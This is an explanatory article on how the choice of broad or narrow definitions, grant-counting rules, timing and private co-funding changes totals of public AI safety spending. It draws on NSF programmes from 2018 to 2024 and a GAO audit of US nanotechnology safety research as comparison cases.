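# Political consequences of broad and narrow definitions of public AI safety spending

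## What counts as public AI safety spending, and who is affected by the definition

Public AI safety spending is what governments spend on research to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). No government publishes an agreed total. In the United States, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, reports to Congress every year what each agency spends on AI research in general. NITRD (2026) put the president's request for AI research in fiscal year 2026 at just over $2.8 billion. It sorts federal computing research into 12 subject categories, none of which is AI safety. Research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable falls under the general AI category, with no separate figure, and privacy shares a category with cybersecurity.

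The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* set out to measure AI research grants from 13 funding bodies and found no comprehensive method for comparing countries or agencies. It covered AI research of every kind, so anyone who wants a figure for safety has to build one and decide what to include.

### The broad count and the narrow count

A broad count of public AI safety spending covers all research meant to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. A narrow count covers only research on frontier risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced AI systems (frontier AI), either because people misuse them or because humans lose control of them. Most of the additional research in the broad count concerns present harms, meaning those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and deception.

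For the broad count, the nearest thing to an official American list of topics comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of what the agency calls trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job intended for it, and goes on doing it;
- safety: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
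- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from them;
- accountability and transparency: people can find out how it came to be and who answers for it;
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy;
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

Safety in the ordinary sense is one of the seven items on NIST's list. NIST wrote the list to help organisations manage risk and is now revising the framework that contains it. Analysts have since used the list to sort budgets. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, drew on it to classify grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of academic AI research. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field at least as broadly in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that it includes any research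 aimed at reducing harm from AI.

Public money spent on testing "debate" counts as AI safety spending under both the broad and narrow definitions. In debate, an AI system defends its answer against a challenger, often a copy of itself, while a human judges the exchange. The hope is that this will let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate is a form of alignment research, which the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as work on building AI that follows human intent and stays under human control.

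A New York University project counts as AI safety spending only under the broad definition. NYU (2021) announced $1 million for it from a programme that NSF ran with Amazon, to develop tools that help public bodies make fair decisions in housing, criminal justice and health. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of a project that uses machine learning to study rainfall and temperature records. That project counts under neither definition, because it wasn't designed to make AI less harmful.

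Some grants are harder to classify. A list of grants from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies risks from advanced AI, includes a project on the privacy risks of models that work out where a photograph was taken. The project's topic is a present harm, but anyone who uses the institute's whole budget as a narrow count of safety spending includes it.

### Four choices that move a total

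**Which topics qualify.** Even after choosing a broad or narrow definition, people can disagree about which topics it covers. Research that teaches an image-recognition model to rely on real patterns in its data instead of accidental ones belongs in a broad count, but whether it belongs in a narrow one depends on whether the person counting thinks the method will carry over to frontier systems. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on what AI security means but not on what AI safety means. Some included biased decisions in AI safety, while others limited it to whether a system works reliably.

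Counting by computer still requires judgement about what to include. The OECD team classed a project as AI-related if its abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones. A safety count built the same way would depend on the words applicants used, so describing the same research in different words could raise or lower the total.

**How much of a mixed grant to count.** Many grants have several aims. A count can include the whole grant if any aim qualifies, include it only if the main aim qualifies, or include a fraction. For AI research in general, NITRD separates "core" spending, where AI is the main emphasis, from "crosscut" spending, where it is not. The $2.8 billion request for 2026 is $1,834 million of core spending plus $989 million in fractions of other programmes. The fractions make up most of the total for some agencies. The National Institutes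 of Health, for example, had $172 million of core AI research in that request, or $748 million with the fractions included.

The same effect can change safety totals. The Federation of American Scientists calculated a higher share for trustworthy AI at NSF when it counted grants that only partly focused on it. Someone still has to judge the aims of the research. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a classifier on researchers' own assessments of how far their work served the United Nations' development goals. If researchers have an interest in saying their work serves safety, a safety classifier trained this way would reproduce the resulting bias.

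A grant can be added to a spending total when a minister announces it, when a legislature approves it or when the treasury pays it. The NITRD tables list final budget authority for 2024, enacted appropriations for 2025 and a request for 2026. Even final budget authority is only permission to commit funds, and payment can come much later. The AI Security Institute, for example, normally pays grants monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones.

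Announcements can also overstate spending because some of the amounts are maximums or promises. NSF offered its 2022 fairness researchers "up to" $9.5 million. In February 2026 British ministers promised a second round of alignment grants for that summer, but according to the fund's own page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Figures published in advance can also be too low. NITRD observes that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed the request.

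Budgets are also hard to compare when they cover different lengths of time. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compared the budgets of national AI safety institutes and found that the United States had announced the least, at most $10 million. But some of the other budgets covered several years. The group called the American figure "middling at best" on a yearly basis. The European Union's budget had no stated period, so the group had to assume it would last five years to calculate a yearly figure.

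**Whether to include private money.** Governments often share the cost of a programme with companies or charities. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the budgets in its award listings cover only NSF's portion. By contrast, the £27 million alignment fund described in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others. Two weeks later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the £27 million to Parliament, though he described the fund as a consortium. Its backers also include Canadian and Australian public bodies, and the government gave no split beyond OpenAI's share, so readers cannot work out how much British taxpayers contributed.

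### An invented portfolio

Suppose a research council announces five multi-year grants, and a year later somebody asks how much the country spends on AI safety. The figures below are invented and in millions.

| Invented grant | Public money announced | Private money announced | Part of the work that is safety | Public money paid in year one | Count it falls in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of frontier models | 8 | 4 | all | 2 | both |
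| Bias in hiring software | 8 | 2 | all | 2 | broad only |
| Medical diagnosis, with privacy protection | 6 | 0 | one third | 3 | broad only |
| New frontier model, with safeguards against misuse | 20 | 0 | one quarter | 4 | both |
| Weather forecasting | 12 | 0 | none | 3 | neither |

The broadest definition counts every grant with any safety aim at its full announced value, including private money, for a total of 48 (12 + 10 + 6 + 20). The narrowest counts only the frontier-risk part of the public money already paid, for a total of 3 (2 from the first grant and a quarter of the 4 from the fourth). The steps between them are as follows.

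| Counting rule | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grants, as announced, private money included | 48 | 32 |
| Safety part only, as announced, private money included | 29 | 17 |
| Safety part only, as announced, public money only | 23 | 13 |
| Safety part only, public money paid in year one | 6 | 3 |

The highest total is sixteen times the lowest, even though the underlying research is the same. In this example, the choice of topics accounts for less of the spread than the other three choices do. With those three held fixed, the broad count is at most double the narrow one, but a narrow count on generous rules (32) is more than five times a broad count on strict rules (6). A comparison between two countries, or between a minister's figure and a critic's, therefore means little until both sides have settled all four choices, and labelling a total "broad" or "narrow" settles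 only the choice of topics.

### Who has a stake

Ministers want to announce a large headline figure, which may cover several years, several purposes or money already promised. Funding agencies have to produce the grants behind it. An agency under pressure to do more on safety can start a new programme or describe existing grants differently, which costs less. Legislators need a figure they can hold a government to, and their choice of comparison also matters. When Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, argued in September 2024 that the United States was underfunding its AI Safety Institute, she compared institute budgets, which leave out everything NSF spends.

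Researchers who study present harms could lose both grants and standing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundary affects who counts as an expert and who gets a place in public discussion, and the effect grows once funders build that boundary into their programmes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers accepted at academic conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. Ethics papers focused on race also rose, from 17 to 69, but stayed at 5–7% of ethics research. These publication counts don't show what public funders did.

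Researchers on frontier risk worry that a broad definition will hide their field's funding in a total made up mostly of other work. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of priorities in AI reliability and security research urged Congress and NSF to fund neglected areas directly, and it defined a tractable area as one where $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. That amount would stand out in a narrow count but be easy to miss in a budget of $2.8 billion. The field is also small enough for one government fund to matter. When Britain launched its alignment fund at £15 million, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that with the roughly $12 million that the largest philanthropic funder had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

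Campaigners support both broad and narrow definitions. Civil rights and digital rights groups have reason to want any official definition of safety to include fairness and privacy. Groups concerned with frontier risk tend to argue from a single institution's budget. For example, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) has an operating budget of $15 million and needs at least $84 million a year.

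### Four claims to test

People who argue over the definition make four claims about what it does politically.

1. *Broad counts let governments claim more.* As arithmetic this is certain. What needs evidence is whether the larger figure earns a government anything, or whether auditors and opponents take it apart.

2. *Broad counts bring present-harm advocates in.* Adding two groups' grants together does not make them allies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped over 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers connect mostly with their own side, with fragile links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) names funding as a heavy influence on the split but leaves open how far particular funders encourage conflict or cooperation. Support for the claim would have to come from joint campaigns, or from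 advocates defending each other's money.

3. *Narrow counts sharpen the case for frontier-risk money.* A small total makes for a striking contrast with what companies spend on building AI. A broad count can blunt the same request, because a minister can answer that the country already spends a great deal on safety. For the claim to hold, new money has to have followed, and the figure has to have helped bring it. An alarming test result or a change of minister could have done the same.

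4. *Narrow counts push other constituencies out.* This is probably the hardest to establish. A government hostile to fairness research may cut it whichever count it uses, and the narrow definition may come afterwards as a description of what is left. The clearest evidence would be a topic that lost money or access after officials narrowed the definition, in a place where nobody was attacking the topic itself.

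## Three safety totals for one US agency, 2018 to 2024

NSF did not publish a figure for its spending on safety research in these years, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. Estimates based on a White House announcement, the budget of a single small programme or a sample of NSF's grants ranged from about $10 million a year to more than $100 million.

### The $140 million announcement

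On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss their responsibility for making AI safe. The White House published three commitments alongside the meeting. NSF would put $140 million into seven new National AI Research Institutes, AI companies would let the public test their models at a hackers' conference, and officials would draft rules for the government's own use of AI. Only the commitment to the institutes included a sum of money. The White House presented them as an investment in "responsible" AI, an official label for AI developed with attention to ethics, rights and safety, though there is no agreement on exactly what it covers.

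NSF named the seven institutes the same day.

| Subject | Lead university | What the institute set out to do | Funding partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Maryland | Bring ethics, human rights and public participation into the design of AI | NIST |
| Cybersecurity | California, Santa Barbara | Use AI agents to anticipate and counter attacks on computer networks | Department of Homeland Security, IBM |
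| Farming and forestry | Minnesota | Estimate greenhouse gas emissions and make carbon accounting cheaper | Department of Agriculture |
| Brain science and AI | Columbia | Connect AI research with neuroscience | Department of Defense |
| Decision-making | Carnegie Mellon | Help emergency managers and health officials respond to crises | None named |
| Learning skills | Illinois, Urbana-Champaign | Support children's persistence, resilience and collaboration | Department of Education |
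| Speech and language | Buffalo | Screen young children for speech and language difficulties | Department of Education |

NSF's call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), offered $16 million to $20 million per institute over four to five years. All seven winners received about the maximum. The Institute of Education Sciences, the education department's research arm, lists in *INVITE* $19,998,745 for the Illinois institute from June 2023 to May 2028. The University of Minnesota's *U of M to lead new AI Institute* gives $20 million over five years for its farming and forestry institute. UC Santa Barbara's *The ACTION Institute*, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making* and the University at Buffalo (2023) give the same terms for theirs. DefenseScoop reported around $20 million over five years for Columbia,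 and BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness* reported $20 million over five years for Maryland.

Spread over five years, the $140 million comes to $28 million a year, or $4 million for each institute, including the one devoted to trustworthy AI.

At least $40 million of the $140 million came from outside NSF's budget, not counting the unstated shares from IBM and the remaining agencies. The Department of Agriculture paid for the farming institute in full, the Pentagon contributed $10 million to Columbia's institute, and the education department paid half of Buffalo's $20 million. NSF also appears to commit its part in instalments. HigherGov, which collects federal award data, shows NSF's commitment to Buffalo rising from $10 million to $12 million and lists the Santa Barbara agreement at $8.3 million.

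How much of this money belongs in a safety total depends on the rule for mixed grants. Counting only institutes whose main purpose is to make AI less harmful gives $20 million, one-seventh of the amount announced. Counting the safety-related share of each grant would add something, because NSF had required the education institutes to deal with algorithmic bias, transparency, security and privacy, and had asked for decision-making models that people could understand. The cybersecurity institute would add less than its name suggests, because NSF wanted AI that defends computer networks and warned that proposals mainly about attacks on machine learning itself were unlikely to qualify.

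A narrow count of the $140 million would be close to zero. NSF's description of the trustworthy AI theme left room for work on frontier risk. In it, NSF wrote that trust becomes a harder problem as researchers pursue general AI, and that people want to know such systems will act in their interests. But the Maryland team won with a plan centred on participation, rights and governance. In August 2026 its institute was still making small grants of its own, with just over $515,000 going to five new projects on topics that included safer drones and helping local governments with AI policy (Ventsias, 2026).

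### What the "responsible AI" label bought

NSF had set the $140 million, the seven awards and the six research themes in October 2021, 19 months before the announcement and more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the label did not bring in the money. The agency had planned to announce the winners in about April 2023. The White House was therefore presenting the result of an earlier competition, roughly on schedule, as part of its response to new public worry about AI.

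In the meantime, the institutes had been relabelled, with a new description for the same work. In 2021 NSF introduced them by promising better health care, national security, transport and education, and American leadership in AI. Trustworthy AI was one of six themes. In 2023 the White House said that the institutes as a group pursued advances that are "ethical, trustworthy, responsible, and serve the public good".

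The new description spread quickly. Government Technology applied it to all 25 institutes in an article about speech therapy, although NSF had set up 18 of them in earlier rounds. The University of Minnesota's *AI-CLIMATE*, a set of slides from the farming institute, repeats it almost word for word. CITRIS, a Californian research centre with staff in the cybersecurity institute, went further, describing all seven new institutes as a sweeping effort on the security of AI. A Nextgov article, which the Maryland institute reposted as TRAILS's *New AI Research Funding to Focus on Six Areas*, called the money a "major influx in new funding".

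The White House also said that the institutes would extend the network of participating organisations "into nearly every state". That network included all 25 institutes and their partners. The universities leading the seven new institutes are in six states. Geographical spread helps a research agency politically because it gives members of Congress something to announce to their constituents, and several did.

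When members of Congress announced these awards, they mostly talked about benefits other than safety. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and two colleagues announced the Buffalo award in January 2023, four months before the White House event. In *Schumer, Gillibrand, Higgins Announces $20 Million* (2023), released by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, they discussed research jobs, the economy of western New York and children who struggle to communicate, but not AI safety. Schumer also credited his own legislation expanding NSF. On 4 May, Congresswoman Summer Lee, who represents Pittsburgh, announced the Carnegie Mellon award. Her office's *Congresswoman Summer Lee Announces $20M NSF AI Research Award* (2023) mentions ethical AI, but the local benefits it lists are training for first responders, classroom materials and leadership programmes. An institute for speech therapy or disaster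 response would have been worth announcing under any label, so the "nearly every state" benefit came from how NSF distributes institutes and owed little to the word "responsible".

Officials also used the same awards for several headline figures and ceremonies. On 4 May 2023 the Illinois institute's $20 million award was counted as part of NSF's $140 million. The Institute of Education Sciences' *AI Institute* (2023) also describes it as part of a "$500 million investment" by the federal government in AI. Officials announced the Buffalo institute in January 2023 and again in May, and NSF acknowledged that the second announcement repeated the first. In April 2024 Schumer and NSF's director cut the ribbon in Buffalo, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI Institute for Exceptional Education*.

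Nobody seems to have challenged the White House on whether farming or speech therapy counted. The most detailed response was *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a line-by-line annotation of the announcement by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Josh Wallin compared the institutes with more than $3.2 billion of federal AI spending in fiscal year 2022 and said they might be "a drop in the bucket", though useful for coordinating researchers. Tim Fist wrote that research on making AI safe was far behind research on making it more capable, and that government funding might help. Bill Drexel welcomed the plan to build up AI in important sectors. So even specialists in AI safety treated the $140 million as too small and did not break it down.

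The administration's most likely gain was a figure to announce on the day. Without the institutes, its response to the companies would have been a public test and a promise of draft rules. It is harder to say whether the label won the administration any additional support. Only one of the seven institutes matched the concerns of the civil rights groups that the White House said it was consulting, and NSF had planned for that institute before the announcement was written.

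### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) programme nine weeks before the White House event, but the White House did not mention it. The programme offered $20 million over two budget years, $10 million in each, for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Universities and non-profit research organisations could apply for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four.

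Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then among the main funders of research on frontier risk, gave NSF $5 million for the programme. If the donation was part of the $20 million, a quarter of the money was private and $15 million was public. Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures could observe the review of proposals and read anonymised reviews, but NSF made the decisions. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal.

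NSF defined safety more strictly here than in the institutes competition. Developers usually evaluate a machine learning system on a fixed set of test cases, but NSF argued that a good score is weak evidence of how the system will behave in conditions nobody tested. Applicants therefore had to state precisely what safe behaviour meant for their system and what they assumed about its surroundings. They also had to provide and validate a method for checking how far the system met that standard, using experiments on a real system for the larger grants. The failures NSF wanted to prevent included crashes, wrong predictions, systems reporting unjustified confidence, and systems competently pursuing an objective nobody intended. The last is a central worry in research on frontier risk.

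NSF also ruled out proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. For example, the programme would not fund a team to raise the share of pedestrians that a car's camera system recognises on a standard test, even though better recognition would prevent accidents. It could fund a team to build a monitor that detects when the camera's input is unlike the system's training data and slows the car down.

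The rule matters for counting because almost any improvement to an AI system makes some accident less likely. Without it, researchers could truthfully describe a large part of NSF's ordinary AI portfolio as safety research. But the rule depends on the main way a project improves safety, so a method that makes a system both easier to control and more powerful would still be eligible.

NSF also would not fund research on securing AI systems against adversaries, which makes the programme hard to place in either count. This research belongs in a broad count because security is on NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics. Some of it also belongs in a narrow count, because protecting advanced models from people who want to misuse them is part of frontier risk.

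NSF announced the first 11 projects, which totaled $10.9 million and averaged just under $1 million each. Most of them concerned robots, vehicles, power grids and the general theory of systems that learn by trial and error. Princeton researchers planned a system that would monitor self-driving cars and home robots and step in when necessary. A University of Virginia team would generate rare but realistic traffic situations to find faults in driving software. Virginia Tech and Berkeley would stress-test learning systems used in power networks.

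Only two project summaries clearly concern systems that generate content. Harvard researchers would look for mathematical assurances that generative AI such as ChatGPT stays within its intended behaviour, in both the near and long term. Researchers at UCLA and Illinois would write algorithms to enforce safety constraints on AI-generated sequences. NSF said their work would help align AI with human values and prevent bias and discrimination, so the agency's most tightly defined safety programme also covers a present harm. At the average project size, the two grants total about $2 million.

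Open Philanthropy nevertheless classified its $5 million under potential risks from advanced AI. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether methods developed on robots and power grids carry over to frontier systems. Either way, the same money could appear as frontier-risk spending in the donor's accounts and mostly as research on autonomous machines in a list of NSF projects.

The programme's page is now marked "archived". NSF had planned only two rounds, and the last deadline was 16 January 2024, a year before the change of administration. Archiving a call after its final deadline is routine and is not by itself evidence of a political decision. Evidence of a political decision would have to come from what happened to the grants, or from a decision to refuse a successor programme on political grounds.

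### Sorting 500 grants by hand

The first two totals depend on what officials chose to put under a heading. The Federation of American Scientists instead tried to find out what NSF's grants were for, by studying fiscal years 2018 to 2022 at the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering, which funds most of NSF's AI research.

The analysts began by searching NSF's public award database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "natural language processing", which returned about 1,000 grants a year. They kept the search broad because they preferred discarding irrelevant grants later to missing relevant ones. They then gave each grant a random number and kept the 100 grants with the lowest numbers from each year, which made a sample of 500.

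The analysts read the title and abstract of each of these grants and decided on its main research direction. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI: interpretability, fairness, privacy, and "robustness/safety", which covered reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions or under attack.

The analysts classified the remaining AI grants as "capabilities" if they aimed to make systems more competent, or "applications" if they used existing methods in another field. They excluded grants that were not about AI. They also assigned some projects a second or third direction.

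The four directions together received about 10 to 15% of the directorate's AI funding in a typical year. Robustness and safety accounted for about 6%, interpretability for about 2% and fairness for about 2%. Privacy rose from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, and the analysts could not say why. When they included every project with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI, the share over the five years was roughly 18%.

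The federation asked readers to treat these numbers cautiously, with good reason, because the sample is small. With 100 abstracts a year, a topic with a 2% share may rest on one or two grants. If all 100 abstracts described AI grants of equal size, a true share of 12% could easily appear as anything from 6% to 18% in one year's sample. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the abstracts did not concern AI and grants differ in value. The rise in privacy research may be real, but a handful of awards may account for much of it. The rise is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the federation's finding that the combined share showed no trend, because a gain of more than five percentage points in one topic should have raised the total unless the others fell.

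Sorting projects by their abstracts can also mislead, because an abstract can leave out an aim that takes up much of the full proposal or feature one that takes up little of the work. Many abstracts described plans to involve researchers from under-represented groups. The analysts avoided one version of this problem by not counting these plans as fairness research, because they wanted projects that make the models themselves less biased. A search for words such as "bias" or "underrepresented" could not make that distinction.

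One of the federation's recommendations would make a repeat of the study harder to interpret. NSF judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", meaning their benefit to society. The federation suggested that NSF treat trustworthy AI as one of these benefits, or ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to it, and tell reviewers to favour work that does. Applicants would then have a reason to mention trustworthiness in every proposal, whether or not they had changed their research.

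### From shares to dollars

The federation compared its estimates with the nearly $800 million a year in NSF funding for AI research. Applying the federation's percentages to that figure gives the following range.

| What is counted | Share | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes devoted to trustworthy AI | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Grants mainly about robustness and safety | about 6% | $48 million |
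| Grants mainly about any of the four directions | 10–15% | $80–120 million |
| Grants with at least a partial focus on any of the four | about 18% | $144 million |

The amounts below the first row are illustrative, because the percentages come from one directorate while the $800 million covers all of NSF. If the other directorates mostly use AI as a tool for their own sciences, the true amounts are lower. The percentages also cover 2018 to 2022, while the federation wrote after NSF had announced the 2023 institutes.

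The first row comes from the federation, which compared about $20 million a year in dedicated programmes with the $800 million. Its examples were the trustworthy AI institute, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the fairness programme that NSF ran with Amazon. The $20 million is plausible, since the institute cost $4 million a year, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems offered $10 million and the 2022 fairness awards were worth up to $9.5 million. Together these make up to $23.5 million, including the partners' contributions.

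Using the same study and a broad list of topics, a critic of NSF could say that it spent 2.5% of its AI budget on trustworthy AI, and a defender could say 18%, about seven times as much. Most of the gap comes from whether one counts programmes by name or grants by content. On these figures, at least three-quarters of NSF's trustworthy AI research was in ordinary grants, outside any programme whose name would draw political attention.

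The seven institutes in the White House announcement together cost $28 million a year, including the ones for farming and speech therapy. A count of ordinary grants would have supported a claim roughly three to four times as large, on better evidence, but someone would have had to read the grants, and there would have been no new institutes to open. The broad label produced a smaller yearly figure than careful counting would have, but it was useful to the administration because it let them present existing plans as news.

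None of the four rows is a narrow count. The 6% for robustness and safety comes closest, but it includes work on image recognition that may not apply to frontier systems. Some interpretability research might also belong in a narrow count. NSF probably spent well below $48 million a year specifically on frontier risk during the years the federation studied, and may have spent very little. Most of those years came before large language models were widely used. The federation urged NSF to put more emphasis on making large models such as GPT-4 trustworthy.

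No one appears to have repeated the exercise for 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), sorts federal notices of AI funding by what recipients will do with AI, such as developing tools, carrying out research or teaching, but it does not separate out safety research. The agency-wide investments listed in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) include artificial intelligence and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace", but there is no separate item for AI safety.

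The older shares may no longer hold. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has closed to applicants, fairness research came under political attack after January 2025, and NSF now describes its interest in the field differently. The summary of its current page, NSF's *Super Intelligence*, lists the aims of its investments as new discoveries, benefits to American enterprise, a larger workforce and economic competitiveness. It does not mention safety or trustworthiness, but a change to a web page, like the White House's wording in 2023, is a poor guide to what the grants contain.

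## Nanotechnology safety research, where auditors checked the government's count

The Federation of American Scientists had to classify NSF's AI grants itself because the government published no safety figure that anyone could check. The government did report every year how much of its nanotechnology research was about safety, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, twice reviewed the underlying projects one by one.

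Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Materials can behave differently at this scale, which makes them useful to manufacturers but also makes it hard to predict how they will affect people and the environment. Some nanoparticles are small enough to enter cells.

### The official safety category

The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to coordinate research across federal agencies, and 25 agencies were taking part by 2008. The initiative has no research budget. Each agency chooses its own projects and reports its spending to the White House budget office under a fixed list of subject headings.

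At first, the agencies counted safety research under "societal dimensions", along with education and research on ethical, legal and social questions. As concern about the risks grew, they agreed to report safety spending separately starting in fiscal year 2005, and in December 2007 they made "environment, health, and safety" its own category. The official definition covered only projects whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment. For fiscal year 2006, the agencies reported $37.7 million in safety spending, about 3% of the $1.3 billion the government spent on nanotechnology research.

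### The 2008 audit

In March 2007 the Senate commerce committee and the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus asked GAO to investigate. They wrote that they were "extremely concerned" about the attention safety was getting and about a lack of transparency over the money, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors examined all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in 2006. These agencies accounted for 96% of the reported money. Team members independently read abstracts and grant applications, discussed doubtful cases with the agencies, and changed their minds when officials gave good reasons.

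GAO's auditors concluded that 22 of the projects did not mainly study nanotechnology's risks. These cost $6.5 million of the $37 million that the five agencies reported, or 18%, which GAO rounded to "about 20 percent" in its summary. The remaining $30.5 million was about 2.3% of federal nanotechnology research spending. Agencies outside the audit had reported another $1.6 million, which would bring the share to about 2.5% if they had classified all of it correctly.

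Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology against other hazards. NSF had counted research on water and gas filters and on cleaning up contaminated soil. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had counted sensors that detect toxic gases, though it was also studying how the size of inhaled nanoparticles affects their toxicity. All this research might protect people, but only the study of inhaled particles would help a regulator decide whether nanomaterials are dangerous. A government that counts both kinds of work can report more safety research without learning more about the technology's risks.

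NSF had funded 20 of the 22 projects that the auditors rejected. They rejected 30% of the money in NSF's safety total but none of the money reported by the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Institutes of Health or NIST. The size of the overall error therefore depended mostly on how NSF, a large funder, reported its spending.

GAO traced the problem to the list of headings. Until 2004 the initiative had a heading for "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement", and agencies had started many of the 22 projects under it. The new list had no such heading, and programme managers told the auditors that they had put the projects under safety because no other heading was closer. Agencies also had no guidance on dividing a project between headings. Officials could therefore inflate the count unintentionally by listing environmental clean-up as safety research.

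The official count also missed relevant research. The Food and Drug Administration had used its operating funds for 15 studies between 2004 and 2007, including one on whether skin absorbs the titanium dioxide particles in sunscreens. The total left these out because the agency had no research budget. It also left out drug delivery research that produced information about toxicity. Robinson (2008) told a Senate subcommittee in *Nanotechnology* that GAO could not establish how much had been spent on the omitted work. The 2.3% therefore corrects the official count without adding this work, and actual spending on risk research may have been higher.

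GAO recommended that the White House science office give agencies better guidance on what to report as safety research. The office's director, John Marburger, generally accepted the findings but said the count was open to "reasonable, different interpretations". He said that agencies already had more guidance for nanotechnology than for perhaps any other field, and doubted that more detail would improve coordination. The health department wrote that GAO could have examined more closely whether safety funding was adequate. NIST called the audit fair but wanted more attention to its much larger spending on measurement research that makes safety studies possible. NSF, which had made most of the errors, neither agreed nor disagreed.

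### The Wilson Center's count

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and the Pew Charitable Trusts launched in 2005, had been using a much lower figure. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006) reported that Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, put annual spending on risk research at about $11 million. Clayton Teague, who directed the government's nanotechnology coordination office, projected $38 million for 2006. The Wilson Center's *Nanotech Safety Needs Specific Government Risk Research Strategy and Funding* included both Maynard's $11 million estimate and his request for at least $100 million over two years.

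In February 2008 the government published a safety research strategy that listed 246 projects from fiscal year 2006 at a total cost of $68 million, nearly twice the $37.7 million it had already reported for that year. For the new total, the budget office had asked agencies for spending related to any of five areas of research need, regardless of how they had originally categorized it. One of the five areas was instruments and methods for measuring nanomaterials.

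Maynard's team read the published abstracts of the 246 projects and gave each a grade:

- highly relevant: all or most of the research was specifically about nanotechnology's effects on health, safety or the environment;
- substantially relevant: the project had another main aim but an explicit bearing on risk, such as an instrument for both product development and hazard testing;
- some relevance: for example, research on a treatment that also produced useful data on hazards;
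- marginal relevance: basic science or general techniques that might inform risk research indirectly.

In April 2008, Maynard told the House science committee that only 62 of the projects were highly relevant and that these cost about $13 million (Maynard 2008, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*). He also gave totals from his team's inventory, which included relevant projects the government had missed.

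| Count of 2006 safety spending | Millions of dollars | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government, anything related to the five research needs | 68 | 5.2% |
| Wilson Center's inventory, highly or substantially relevant | 37.8 | 2.9% |
| Government, primary purpose only | 37.7 | 2.9% |
| GAO, after removing 22 projects | 30.5 | 2.3% |
| Government's list of 246, highly or substantially relevant | 28.9 | 2.2% |
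| Wilson Center's inventory, highly relevant | 20.4 | 1.6% |
| Government's list of 246, highly relevant | 12.8 | 1.0% |

The highest total is about five times the lowest. The totals of $37.8 million and $37.7 million are probably close by coincidence, since they cover different projects and follow different rules.

The lowest figure is probably too low. It omits the projects missing from the government's list, and Maynard's team had no funding figures for more than a dozen of the highly relevant projects, although some of these may have received nothing in 2006. Grading the projects' relevance also involved judgement. David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, had said in February that 40% of the listed projects were highly relevant, according to the organisation's *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* (2008), but in April Maynard put the share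 at 25%.

A committee of outside experts nevertheless agreed that the government's list was too inclusive. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, the committee found that most listed projects concerned basic science or applications, and called the government's use of them to judge its progress "highly misleading".

In the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), officials replied that for many medical projects they had counted only the small part of the budget that paid for safety assessments such as toxicology tests. They argued that these tests were relevant to risk because regulators would not approve a treatment without them.

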